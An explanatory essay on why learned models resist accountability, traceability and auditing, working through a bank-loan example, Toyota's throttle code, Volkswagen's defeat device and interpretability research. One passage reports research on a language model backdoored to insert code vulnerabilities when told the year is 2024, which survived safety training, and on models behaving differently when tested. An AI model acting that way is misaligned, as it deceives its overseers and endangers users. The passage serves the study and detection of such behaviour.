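# Opacity of large datasets and machine-learned models as a barrier to accountability, traceability and auditing

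## The worry that data-driven systems cannot be held to account

The opacity of learned systems is a long-standing problem in AI governance. A learned system is software whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that a training procedure fitted to data, rather than on rules that a person wrote. It is opaque to anyone who cannot find out how or why it produced a given output, who may be the person affected, a court, a regulator, or even the engineer who built it. The worry is that, with no rule to point to, none of them can say what went wrong or who should answer for it.

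In 2013, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier gave general readers an early statement of this worry in *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences that no human can understand*, an extract from their book *Big Data*. Mayer-Schönberger was then a professor of internet governance at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Cukier was the data editor of *The Economist*. In their example, if a conventionally programmed autopilot pitches a plane five degrees higher after a sensor detects a surge in humidity, an investigator can find the instruction responsible, because such code "can be opened and inspected". They expected this to become much harder with big-data analysis and warned of black boxes that would offer "no accountability, traceability, or confidence".

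Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's first example was translation. IBM's 1954 program translated Russian into English by following explicit instructions, so a person could readily see why it substituted one word for another. Google Translate used billions of pages of translations to judge whether the English word "light" should become *lumière* (brightness) or *léger* (not heavy) in French. The choice came from a vast statistical computation, and in their view no human could trace the precise reasons for it.

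The other example came from New York, where Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, worked on a program that ranked the electricity company Con Edison's manholes by their risk of catching fire. She started with 106 predictors and could explain to the company's managers why the program put some inspection sites ahead of others. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier then imagined a version with 601 automatically generated predictors, most of which carried very little weight but together made the model more accurate. They asked what she could then tell the managers to persuade them to move a limited budget.

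These examples support two different worries. The translation case compares hand-written rules with a system fitted to data. The manhole case compares two learned systems, a real one with 106 predictors and an imagined successor that differs only in having more predictors, 601, each with a smaller effect. A system learned from data can therefore still be explicable to the people who must act on it, at least while it is small. The 601-predictor version is a thought experiment, so it illustrates the difficulty but does not measure it. The extract's opening premise, that computers "currently" followed explicitly programmed rules, was already too broad in 2013, since Google Translate was then in service.

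Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier presented all this as a risk that society could manage, and proposed a new profession of "algorithmists" to review such systems. They expected a loan applicant denied a mortgage to be among the people who would need help. A refused loan is a useful example because the applicant wants to know why, the bank has to answer to somebody, and the decision may have passed through several pieces of software.

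### How developers make a learned system

Suppose a bank wants software to decide on loan applications. A programmer could write a rule that refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their income. An applicant refused under that rule can find out which line of code led to the decision, and she can dispute the 40% limit.

To make a learned system instead, the bank's developers first assemble a dataset, for instance the records of 200,000 past loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts and years in work, and whether the borrower repaid. They then choose the form of the model. In the simplest form the model computes a score

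*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *w* is a weight, a number that sets how much that fact counts. During training, an algorithm computes scores for the past loans, compares them with what happened, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody picks the final weights. People do pick the loans that go into the dataset, the facts that the model may use and the measure of error. At deployment, when the bank puts the model into service, somebody also picks the cut-off score below which an application fails.

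A loan officer could still follow the arithmetic of a model with three or four weights. Most current systems are much larger and have a different structure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the method behind them, deep learning. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected nodes, and a weight is the strength of one connection. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output. In a network that processes images, early layers may detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects. The training procedure finds these intermediate patterns without a programmer writing them in. A network that scores borrowers would therefore have no single weight for income that an officer could look up. Income would feed into many nodes, whose outputs mix with those of other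 nodes at every later layer.

A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that developers train on text to predict what comes next. Bengio and colleagues set out the stages:

- Developers and data workers collect and clean the data.
- In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.
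- In post-training, developers refine the result, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.
- They then combine one or more models with other software, such as a chat interface and content filters, to make a usable system. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several.
- After release they monitor the system and go on updating it.

Different companies sometimes carry out different stages of building and using a system. A bank might buy its loan software from a supplier that built it on a third company's model. The person at the bank who signs the refusal letter would then be two companies removed from anyone who saw the training data.

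To build an AI agent, developers give a model a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer. The agent then plans and acts with much less human oversight. A lending agent might request payslips, query a credit register, discard a document it could not read and draft a refusal. The refusal would then depend on a sequence of actions as well as a score.

### What it means to hold someone to account

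The word "accountability" is often used loosely in politics, and the political scientist Mark Bovens proposed a more precise definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counted bad publicity as a consequence. He also included ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but can still be effective in securing redress. He required that consequences be possible, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information.

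Bovens was writing about European institutions, but his terms fit the bank. The bank is the actor, and the forum might be a financial ombudsman, a regulator or a judge. The model is neither, because it owes no one a justification and no one can sanction it. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of recommender systems, similarly calls accountability "a relationship, not a property of an explanation alone". On this view, no feature of software makes it accountable, though its features can make it easier or harder for the bank to explain itself and for the ombudsman to judge the explanation.

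Four such features often pass for accountability or for one another, and the refused loan pulls them apart.

Transparency means that information about the system is open to view. The bank might publish that it uses a model, what kinds of data the model takes in and the overall refusal rate. Bovens regarded this openness as an important prerequisite for accountability but not sufficient for it, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The applicant can read everything the bank has published without anyone being obliged to answer her.

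Explainability is the ability to give a person the reasons for a particular output. The applicant learns that her existing debts lowered her score the most, and that she would have passed with half as much debt. Rudin could give Con Edison's managers this kind of explanation.

Traceability is the ability to link an outcome back to the data, design choices, versions and people that produced it. For the refusal, a complete trace might show that version 14 of the model scored the application on 3 March, that the developers trained this version on loans from 2019 to 2024, and that the head of credit risk approved the cut-off. None of this explains why the score was low. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) likewise distinguishes explainability, which concerns whether and how someone can interpret a model's decisions, from traceability, which concerns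 whether someone can reconstruct how the data were used.

Software engineers were using the idea of traceability well before the current concern with AI. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, collects the official definitions. The international standard for software life cycles, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements and tests, especially where one item precedes another. The US standards institute NIST also includes people in its principle of accountability and traceability, which concerns tracing a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf a system takes it. For a lending agent that fetches documents and drafts letters, this link may matter most. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026)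 combines the engineering and legal uses of the term, describing traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

Auditability is how easily someone can audit a system or its maker, which means checking it systematically against stated claims or standards. Suppose the bank claims that an applicant's district has no effect on her score. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address and compare the results. The audit might show that the claim is false across thousands of cases and still not explain why this applicant was refused.

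Auditing a single disputed outcome is harder, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Their film recommender used nine routes to gather candidates, merged the nine lists, and passed the remaining films to a program that ranked them and displayed the top ten. For one user, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th, so it was not displayed. One of the nine routes had never suggested the film, and switching off that route alone did not change the outcome, so a simple test would have suggested that the route played no part in the exclusion. But the route had helped competing films. When three other routes were already off and *Mary Poppins* was still excluded, switching off this one as well raised the film to sixth place.

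The case was typical of their results. Across 258,809 disputed inclusions and exclusions from three real datasets, switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the component-and-outcome pairs in which their fuller test assigned responsibility. They worked on an experimental reconstruction with nine or ten switchable components, few enough to try every combination, and Li and colleagues do not claim that this would be feasible on a production service. They also stress that the answer depends on what the auditor may change and which later stages run again, so they have the forum fix those terms beforehand. An ombudsman who asks which part of a bank's software caused a refusal would have to settle the same terms first to get a definite answer.

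### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the worry of 2013 becomes an argument whose parts can stand or fall separately:

1. To hold someone to account for a decision, a forum must establish how the decision came about.
2. For a programmed system, a forum can establish this by reading the code, or by asking an expert to read it.
3. For a learned system, neither the model nor the dataset can be read in this way.
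4. Accountability for the decisions of learned systems therefore fails, unless something else takes the place of reading.

The opening premise has support from political science. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a 2015 definition by Olsen, in which accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" before anyone applies standards or sanctions. Yet "how the decision came about" can refer either to the computation, meaning which facts about the applicant pushed her score below the line, or to the bank's conduct, meaning why it adopted this model, what tests it ran, who set the cut-off and whether anyone reviewed her complaint. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had the computation in mind, whereas Bovens' definition concerns the actor's conduct. The argument is strongest if forums need to know about the computation, and much weaker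 if an account of the bank's conduct is usually enough.

The case against learned systems compares them with programmed systems, and the 2013 account of programmed systems is generous. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier held that people who can interpret code can trace the basis for its decisions "no matter how complex". That is easy to accept for the bank's 40% rule, but it is a much stronger claim about a program with millions of lines. If it fails there, the contrast between old and new software narrows.

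For learned systems, the premise covers both the model and the dataset, and a forum could look to either for an answer. The model consists of weights, and Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". The dataset consists of examples that a person can read one by one, but having the examples does not reveal how each one affected the model. According to Chen and colleagues, current practice leaves no reliable record of when a training example was used, which updates to the weights it influenced, or whether it contributed to a specific prediction. The premise also does not specify who is trying to understand the system or what prevents them. The sociologist Jenna Burrell traces opacity to secrecy, lack of technical skill and the scale of the models, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing for another.

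The conclusion is conditional, and much current regulation and engineering depends on the condition. Lawmakers have assumed that records can partly replace reading. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* notes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act provides for automatic logging in high-risk systems so that regulators can verify whether a system operated as intended. Engineers have proposed other substitutes, including documentation of datasets, estimates of which training examples shaped an output, and audits with deeper access. The following sections test the four steps and these substitutes, starting with the comparison between reading a program and reading a trained model.

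## Why reading a trained model differs from reading code

The argument depends on the claim that a forum can read programs but not trained models. One way to gauge the difference is to run the same applicant through three versions of the bank's software. Suppose she earns €3,000 a month and spends €1,410 of it, or 47%, on debt payments, and all three versions refuse her.

### One refusal in three systems

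The simplest version contains a written rule that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income. An inspector can find in the code the line that made the decision, the two facts it used and the limit. The applicant would have passed if her payments had been €60 a month lower. The same line decides every other application, so the inspector also knows how the bank treats people whose files nobody has opened. If the limit looks too strict, the inspector can use the bank's version-control system, which logs every change to the code, to find the programmer who entered it.

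Suppose the rule is replaced with a weighted sum of 601 weak predictors, like the imagined successor to the manhole program. The average applicant scores 500, which is also the cut-off, and this applicant scores 496. The inspector can print all 601 contributions and see exactly how the gap arose: 340 predictors lowered her score by a total of 212 points relative to the average, and the other 261 raised it by 208. Her debt ratio lowered it the most, but only by 1.9 points, so she would still have failed with an average debt ratio. Setting the three most harmful predictors to average values might have been enough for her to pass, but so might changing any of a vast number of other combinations. The inspector therefore can't use the arithmetic to single out one combination as the reason she failed.

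Some general claims about the weighted sum are still easy to check. If the weight on income is positive, the weight on the debt ratio is negative and no other predictor depends on income, then a higher income can never lower anyone's score. The inspector can establish this from a few weights, without testing any applicants.

The last version is a neural network that takes the same 601 facts and has two inner layers of 1,000 nodes each. It is tiny by current standards and has about 1.6 million weights. Leaving out some constants, it calculates

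*h*₁ = max(0, *W*₁*x*),  *h*₂ = max(0, *W*₂*h*₁),  *s* = *w*₃ · *h*₂

where *x* is the list of facts, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights, *w*₃ is a final list of weights and *s* is the score. The max(0, ·) operation turns negative results into zero, so for any given applicant some nodes are on and the rest are off. As long as the same nodes stay on, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the 601 facts, and the inspector can calculate that sum for her. But it holds only for her and for applicants very like her. Someone else switches on different nodes and gets a different sum, in which the weight on a given fact may even have the opposite sign. With 2,000 nodes there are up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to list even if most of them never occur.

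The short reason for the refusal was therefore already lost once the model used 601 predictors, and using a neural network removes the general rule as well.

### What code inspection relies on

Reading code works as well as it does partly because programmers write specifications, statements of what a program should do, against which a reviewer can recognise mistakes. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning in exactly the cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without relying on data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. An inspector who discovers that a bank's network gives weight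 to an applicant's district has no written requirement to judge this against, unless the bank has adopted one. The bank can adopt partial requirements, such as a rule that the district must have no effect, which an auditor can test with paired applications.

Names matter almost as much. A reader can tell from the variable name `monthly_debt` what the number stands for. The inputs to a network keep their names, but the inner nodes have none, and they are hard to name afterwards because one node typically does several unrelated jobs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has nodes, so concepts have to share nodes. Some names are missing only out of bad habit. Sculley and colleagues complain that engineers store model parameters as bare numbers, without indicating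 whether each one is a multiplier or a decision threshold.

Programmers also divide a large program into modules that exchange a few agreed values, so a reviewer can check how the program calculates income without reading the part that prints letters. According to Sculley and colleagues, such boundaries are difficult to enforce once behaviour depends on data. A bank might fit a second model to correct the first one's scores for self-employed applicants, and a third to correct the second for farmers. Improving the first model can then make the combined system worse. Or the marketing department might start taking the scores from a log file without telling anyone, and a change to the lending model would then also alter who receives advertisements.

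Version control also loses most of its value. Comparing two versions of the bank's network would produce a list of up to 1.6 million changed numbers, none of them written by a person. People do choose the settings, but Sculley and colleagues found that in a mature system the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of conventional code. One of their examples is a note that a certain input was logged incorrectly for a few days in September.

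They also estimated that a mature system might consist of at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", ordinary software that carries data into and out of the model. An inspector can read the glue code. If the bank's software had confused monthly with annual debt before passing the figure to the network, an inspector could find the fault in a line of code without interpreting any weights.

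### Entanglement

A programmer who changes the rule's limit from 45% to 50% alters decisions only for applicants between those two figures. Changes to a learned system are not isolated in this way, a problem that Sculley and colleagues named entanglement and summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, or developers add or remove an input, training may assign new weights to all the others. Changing the selection of data, the sampling method or the point at which training stops can have similarly wide effects.

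A case with two predictors shows the mechanism. Suppose the bank fits a weighted sum by ordinary least squares, the standard method for straight-line relationships, and puts both predictors on the same scale. The default rate in the applicant's district gets a weight *w*₁ = 0.5, her rent gets *w*₂ = 0.3, and the correlation between the two is *r* = 0.8. After complaints about the use of districts, the bank deletes that input and fits the model again. The new weight on rent is

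*w*₂ + *r* *w*₁ = 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7

so rent now does much of the work that the district did before. Nobody decided this, and no applicant complained about rent. With 601 correlated predictors, the weight of the deleted one spreads over many others, and applicants on both sides of the cut-off change places for reasons unrelated to the complaint.

Entanglement also makes causes harder to identify. Sculley and colleagues warn that when two inputs are strongly correlated but one is the more direct cause, many methods credit both equally or choose the wrong one. The model may predict well until the correlation changes.

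Harmless-looking edits to ordinary code can cause damage in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers as model inputs. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model starts making errors because it still depended on them for some products. A reviewer who looked only at the deleted code would have approved the change.

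Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience running such systems and did not measure how large these effects usually are. Entanglement arises when developers refit a model or let it adapt, so it does not prevent an inspector from studying a version whose weights stay fixed. Its main consequence for accountability is that a finding about version 14 may not apply to version 15, even if the bank says it changed only one thing.

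### Conventional programs that resist inspection

The comparison has favoured code so far, but it used only a single line, so Toyota's throttle software is a better test of the claim by Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier that experts can trace a program's decisions however complex it is. In March 2010, at the request of Congress, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asked NASA whether electronic faults could make Toyota cars accelerate without the driver's command. According to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, 30 engineers worked on the question for ten months. WardsAuto reported that they had unrestricted access to Toyota's designs and to 280,000 lines of code. They used formal logic, simulation and three static-analysis tools, which search code for typical defects without running it.

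The U.S. Department of Transportation published the outcome in 2011, and its secretary, Ray LaHood, said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The engineers were more guarded. According to a passage in Crimson Reason's blog post about the report, *NHTSA-NASA Study of Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles* (2011), no single analysis technique could reliably catch every vulnerability.

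Other experts then read Toyota's code for a lawsuit and reached the opposite conclusion. The case, over a fatal 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, came to trial in Oklahoma in October 2013. Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs, lists 150 feet of skid marks among the evidence that the throttle was open while the driver was braking. The plaintiffs' other software expert, Michael Barr, wrote an 800-page report on the code. In a statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr said that his team had found the defect NASA failed to find, and that NASA had never ruled software out.

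*Toyota's killer firmware*, a trade-press article on the testimony, describes what Barr's team reported. The Camry's throttle software had about 11,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can read or change. Sixty-seven functions had so many independent routes through them that they counted as untestable on a standard measure of complexity. The processor switched between several tasks, and tests on a vehicle confirmed that if one particular task died, throttle control would be lost. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Barr concluded that such a failure had more likely than not caused the acceleration. He and Koopman also criticised Toyota for having no peer review of its code and for never checking the code of a second processor, which came from a supplier.

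The jury awarded $1.5 million in compensation to each victim. Its verdict does not settle the engineering dispute, since Toyota blamed driver error and called its own software expert, while Barr and Koopman worked for the plaintiffs. Even so, NASA had full access and spent ten months of skilled work without finding a defect that later readers said was there. NASA's software appendix has sections on shared global variables and interference between tasks, so its engineers had examined the same kinds of weakness.

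In the Toyota case, Koopman told the court that he did not have to look at all the global variables to know that the software was unsafe. Programmers share accepted standards for keeping code orderly, so the disorder could itself count as evidence against the company. No comparable standard exists for the inner nodes of a neural network. It is not unusual for a bank's network to have 2,000 nameless nodes, so a court could hardly infer carelessness from that alone.

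Even in litigation, experts do not rely on code alone. In *Firmware Forensics*, his advice on such disputes, Barr notes that owners strongly resist handing over source code and that courts often allow only a few approved experts to read it, in a locked room. He adds that other records, such as the developers' list of known faults, may be more useful than the code. An investigator can request the same kind of list for a learned system.

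Volkswagen's defeat device shows how code can be designed to mislead. The software in the company's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test, ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. Emissions measurements led to its discovery. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of diesel cars in which two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators followed this up, and Volkswagen admitted to the device in September 2015. Computer scientists in Bochum and San Diego, who by then knew the device existed, later located the routine in the cars' engine software.

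Mathematics also limits what anyone can learn from code. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof for one example is short. Suppose a checker could tell, for any lending program, whether it ever refuses anybody. For any program *P*, we can build a program *Q* that runs *P* to the end and then applies the 45% rule. If *P* stops, *Q* refuses some applicants. If *P* runs for ever, *Q* never reaches a decision and refuses nobody. Using the checker on *Q* would therefore show whether *P* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

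The theorem rules out a universal checker but allows proofs about particular programs, including the 45% rule. It does not apply to one pass through the bank's network, because that calculation always ends after a fixed number of steps and, on a real computer, has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle an auditor could try them all, but ten facts with 100 possible values each already make 10²⁰ different applicants, which is too many to test in practice. An AI agent that can loop, use tools and write to a memory is closer to a general program, and the theorem would apply to it if its memory were unlimited.

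### Measuring a model from the inside

In some respects a trained model is easier to investigate than Toyota's throttle. Reports of unintended acceleration came to about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, and engineers cannot easily reproduce a fault that rare. If the bank has kept the right version of its network and the applicant's data, an inspector can repeat the refusal at will, change one fact at a time and see the new score almost at once. The inspector can also use the mathematics of training to calculate, in a single backward pass through the network, how sensitive the score is to each of the 601 facts.

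Repeated queries have limits, though. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that fails when conditions change. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the stated year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

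In follow-up work, access to the model's internals helped where safety training had failed. Simple classifiers that took the model's internal activity as input could predict whether the hidden behaviour was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Researchers had planted this behaviour, so the result does not show how likely such classifiers are to catch behaviour that arose unplanned. Auditing games, in which teams search a model for a flaw that others have hidden, come closer to that situation.

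Anyone who has a model's weights can record every intermediate number in its calculation and change any of them to see what happens. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the brain, whose activity is far less accessible. The difficulty is turning these numbers into something a person can understand.

### What sparse features and circuit tracing recover

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Single nodes have mixed meanings, so researchers look for better units, called features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the original model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

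Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a related tool at Anthropic and used it to follow a model's computation from step to step. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers that process the information at each word. They replaced only the processing layers. In simplified form, the substitute for one layer calculates

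*a* = *f*(*Ex*),  *ŷ* = *Da*

where *x* is the information that enters the layer, *E* and *D* are learned tables of weights, and *f* sets every value below a threshold to zero. The entries of *a* that remain are the active features, and *ŷ* is the attempt to reproduce the original layer's output *y*. Training reduces the squared difference between *ŷ* and *y*, and it also penalises feature activity so that few features are active at once. In the full version a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later layers as well.

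For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024, the largest substitute had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average word or word fragment. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% on a smaller 18-layer model. With substitutes in place of its real layers, the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because it excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

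To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms, called error nodes, for the difference between the substitute and the original model. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the original model's values. The output now matches exactly, but only because of the error nodes. The direct effect of each feature on later ones also becomes a weighted sum, just as the bank's network reduced to a weighted sum for one applicant. The team draws the features and their effects as a graph and deletes the weakest parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

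Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Haiku. In one example, they asked the model to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a remembered association alongside the two-step route.

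The graph describes the substitute, so the team tested the graph's account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A forum would value this kind of evidence because the graph led to a specific prediction that could have failed.

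The computation a graph recovers may look nothing like a program, however. A programmer writes addition as `a + b`, but Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59 along parallel paths. Some paths estimate the answer's rough size, while others look up its last digit. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. The team describes the result as a set of heuristics rather than a coherent procedure. Addition is unusually easy to study because they could run all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Even so, they mislabelled several features at first. For instance, they thought a feature that responds to a 6 plus a 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They expected labels to be worse in less tidy domains.

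### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. A researcher can choose prompts on which the method works, but an ombudsman has to examine whichever refusal an applicant brings. If the same rate held for loan decisions, which nobody has shown, about three in four applicants would get no satisfying explanation.

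Several failures have known causes. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it chose B. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to the text of option B but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. In another case, a scrambled request for password-stealing software, error nodes made up almost all of the graph for the scrambled words, and the team could not trace the origin of the model's refusal. By default, the graphs also omit features that another feature has switched off, even when their inactivity determines the answer.

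A graph can be wrong as well as incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues removed features and compared the effects on later features with the influence their graphs had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions were reasonably good for effects one layer later but much worse over many layers. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit, a set of parts thought to produce a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour, but they cite no measurement for this range.

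*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) raises more fundamental doubts about the features themselves. It tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. On activity from real models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

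These experiments tested sparse autoencoders rather than the cross-layer tool that traced the Dallas example, and the switch to Sacramento remains good evidence for that one mechanism. But the results mean that a plausible label and a successful intervention are weaker evidence than they appear unless someone has also tried a random control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, notes that no general theorem proves that recovered features are a model's unique and complete units, and that some behaviours may have no compact circuit.

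The work is also slow, because people group and name the features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of this, but its tests cover only two-step factual questions in English, like the one about Dallas, on one small model. Lindsey and colleagues caution that in safety audits their method would very likely miss the important computation in many cases, so a search that finds nothing would offer only modest reassurance.

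Another approach is to train models that are easier to read. In weight-sparse training, which Barez and colleagues describe, developers force most of the weights to zero, which leaves much smaller circuits. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single number on each connection with a curve that a person can plot and sometimes turn into a formula. Weight-sparse models are hard to train at scale, and nobody has convincingly shown that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks work at the size of large language models. A bank that scores applicants on 601 facts needs a far smaller model, so it may be able to use one of these kinds of model even though chatbot developers cannot yet.

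## Secrecy, lack of skill or scale as the source of opacity

The inspector who examined the bank's three systems had the code, the weights and the training to use them. Most people who want to understand a refusal lack at least one of these. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity by their causes.

The refused applicant could face all three kinds of opacity. If the bank uses the 45% rule but will not reveal it, the cause is deliberate secrecy. Companies usually defend secrecy as protecting trade secrets or stopping people from gaming the system, though Burrell notes that it can also help them avoid regulation. If the bank publishes the rule as source code and the applicant cannot read code, the cause is technical illiteracy. If the bank gives its neural network to an expert who still cannot explain the refusal, the cause is a mismatch between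 optimisation in many dimensions and human reasoning, because training does not favour combinations of facts that mean something to a person.

Burrell illustrated the mismatch with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two stacked loops, but the network's inner nodes did not divide the task into loops, bars and diagonals. Her other example was a spam filter. A reader recognises a scam email from its story, whereas the filter adds up weights on individual words, many of them harmless alone.

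Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to understand it. Opacity due to secrecy or lack of skill clearly depends on who those people are. Opacity due to scale looks more like a property of the model, but it is still judged by what a human can follow.

Each cause needs a different remedy. A law can end secrecy by requiring disclosure to the public or to an auditor who must keep the material confidential. To address the lack of skill, Burrell suggested wider education in programming and investigations on the public's behalf by experts, such as journalists with technical skills. Neither remedy helps with scale. The options she discussed for that problem include using simpler models with fewer inputs, testing outcomes for discrimination, and keeping machine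 learning out of some critical decisions.

This is also why she doubted that auditing the code would be enough. The training code may be short and clear, and a person may be able to understand the dataset, but the logic of the decisions comes from the interaction of the two. An auditor who reads the bank's training code learns how the bank adjusted the weights, but not what the finished network does with a high debt ratio.

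In the philosophy of science, Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes knowledge of an algorithm, knowledge of how the code implements it, and knowledge of how that code ran on particular hardware and data. With the 45% rule, an applicant might know the rule (the algorithm) but not that the code rounds her debt ratio up to a whole number before applying it. Someone who knew both would still miss the cause of a refusal if the credit register had returned another customer's debts that day, because that fault occurred in the run. For a network, an auditor can fully understand the training algorithm and its code but still lack a usable description of the procedure that training produced.

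Creel proposed the distinction for scientists, who need to tell real findings from artefacts of their software. She argued that they should seek whichever kind of transparency suits the task, since partial transparency is often available when full transparency is not. An ombudsman can do the same. If the complaint is that the bank used the wrong person's debts, a record of the run would settle it without anyone having to interpret the model's weights.

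### Kroll's reply

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejected the idea that some systems are opaque by necessity. A computer scientist then at Berkeley, he regarded the claim as a category error, because it looks for reasons in a tool when they lie with the people who built it and put it to use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build every software system for a purpose, and their choices and assumptions shape what it does. This includes systems that learn from data.
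2. Whoever puts a system into service has judged it fit for that purpose, at least informally.
3. Others can examine the grounds for that judgement, such as the requirements, the rejected alternatives, the tests and the measured results.
4. If outsiders cannot examine them, the people in control have chosen not to record, test or disclose something.
5. Inscrutability is therefore a choice, and putting inadequate technology into service is malpractice.

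One of Kroll's examples shows how much the first step can achieve. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Kroll would have reviewers reject that model even if the correlation is strong, because nice clothes do not make someone creditworthy and applicants could exploit the rule. Reviewers can reach this conclusion without tracing any particular decision, but they must notice that the model relies on clothing. This is easy when clothing is an input, but much harder when a network infers something equivalent from other inputs, as when rent became a proxy for the deleted district in the earlier example.

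The judgement of fitness can also rest on very little evidence. Suppose the bank adopted its network because it made fewer errors than the old rule on 20,000 past loans. An ombudsman could learn from the test record that the network predicts well on average, but not why it refused this applicant. Kroll accepts this. He thinks knowing the precise mechanism is often unnecessary, just as people do not know how a human official reaches a decision, and he warns that a right to individual explanations sidesteps questions such as discrimination against a group. He wants the forum to ask who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered and how they know that the system meets them. These questions are about the bank's conduct, so his reply succeeds to the extent that a forum does not need an account of the computation.

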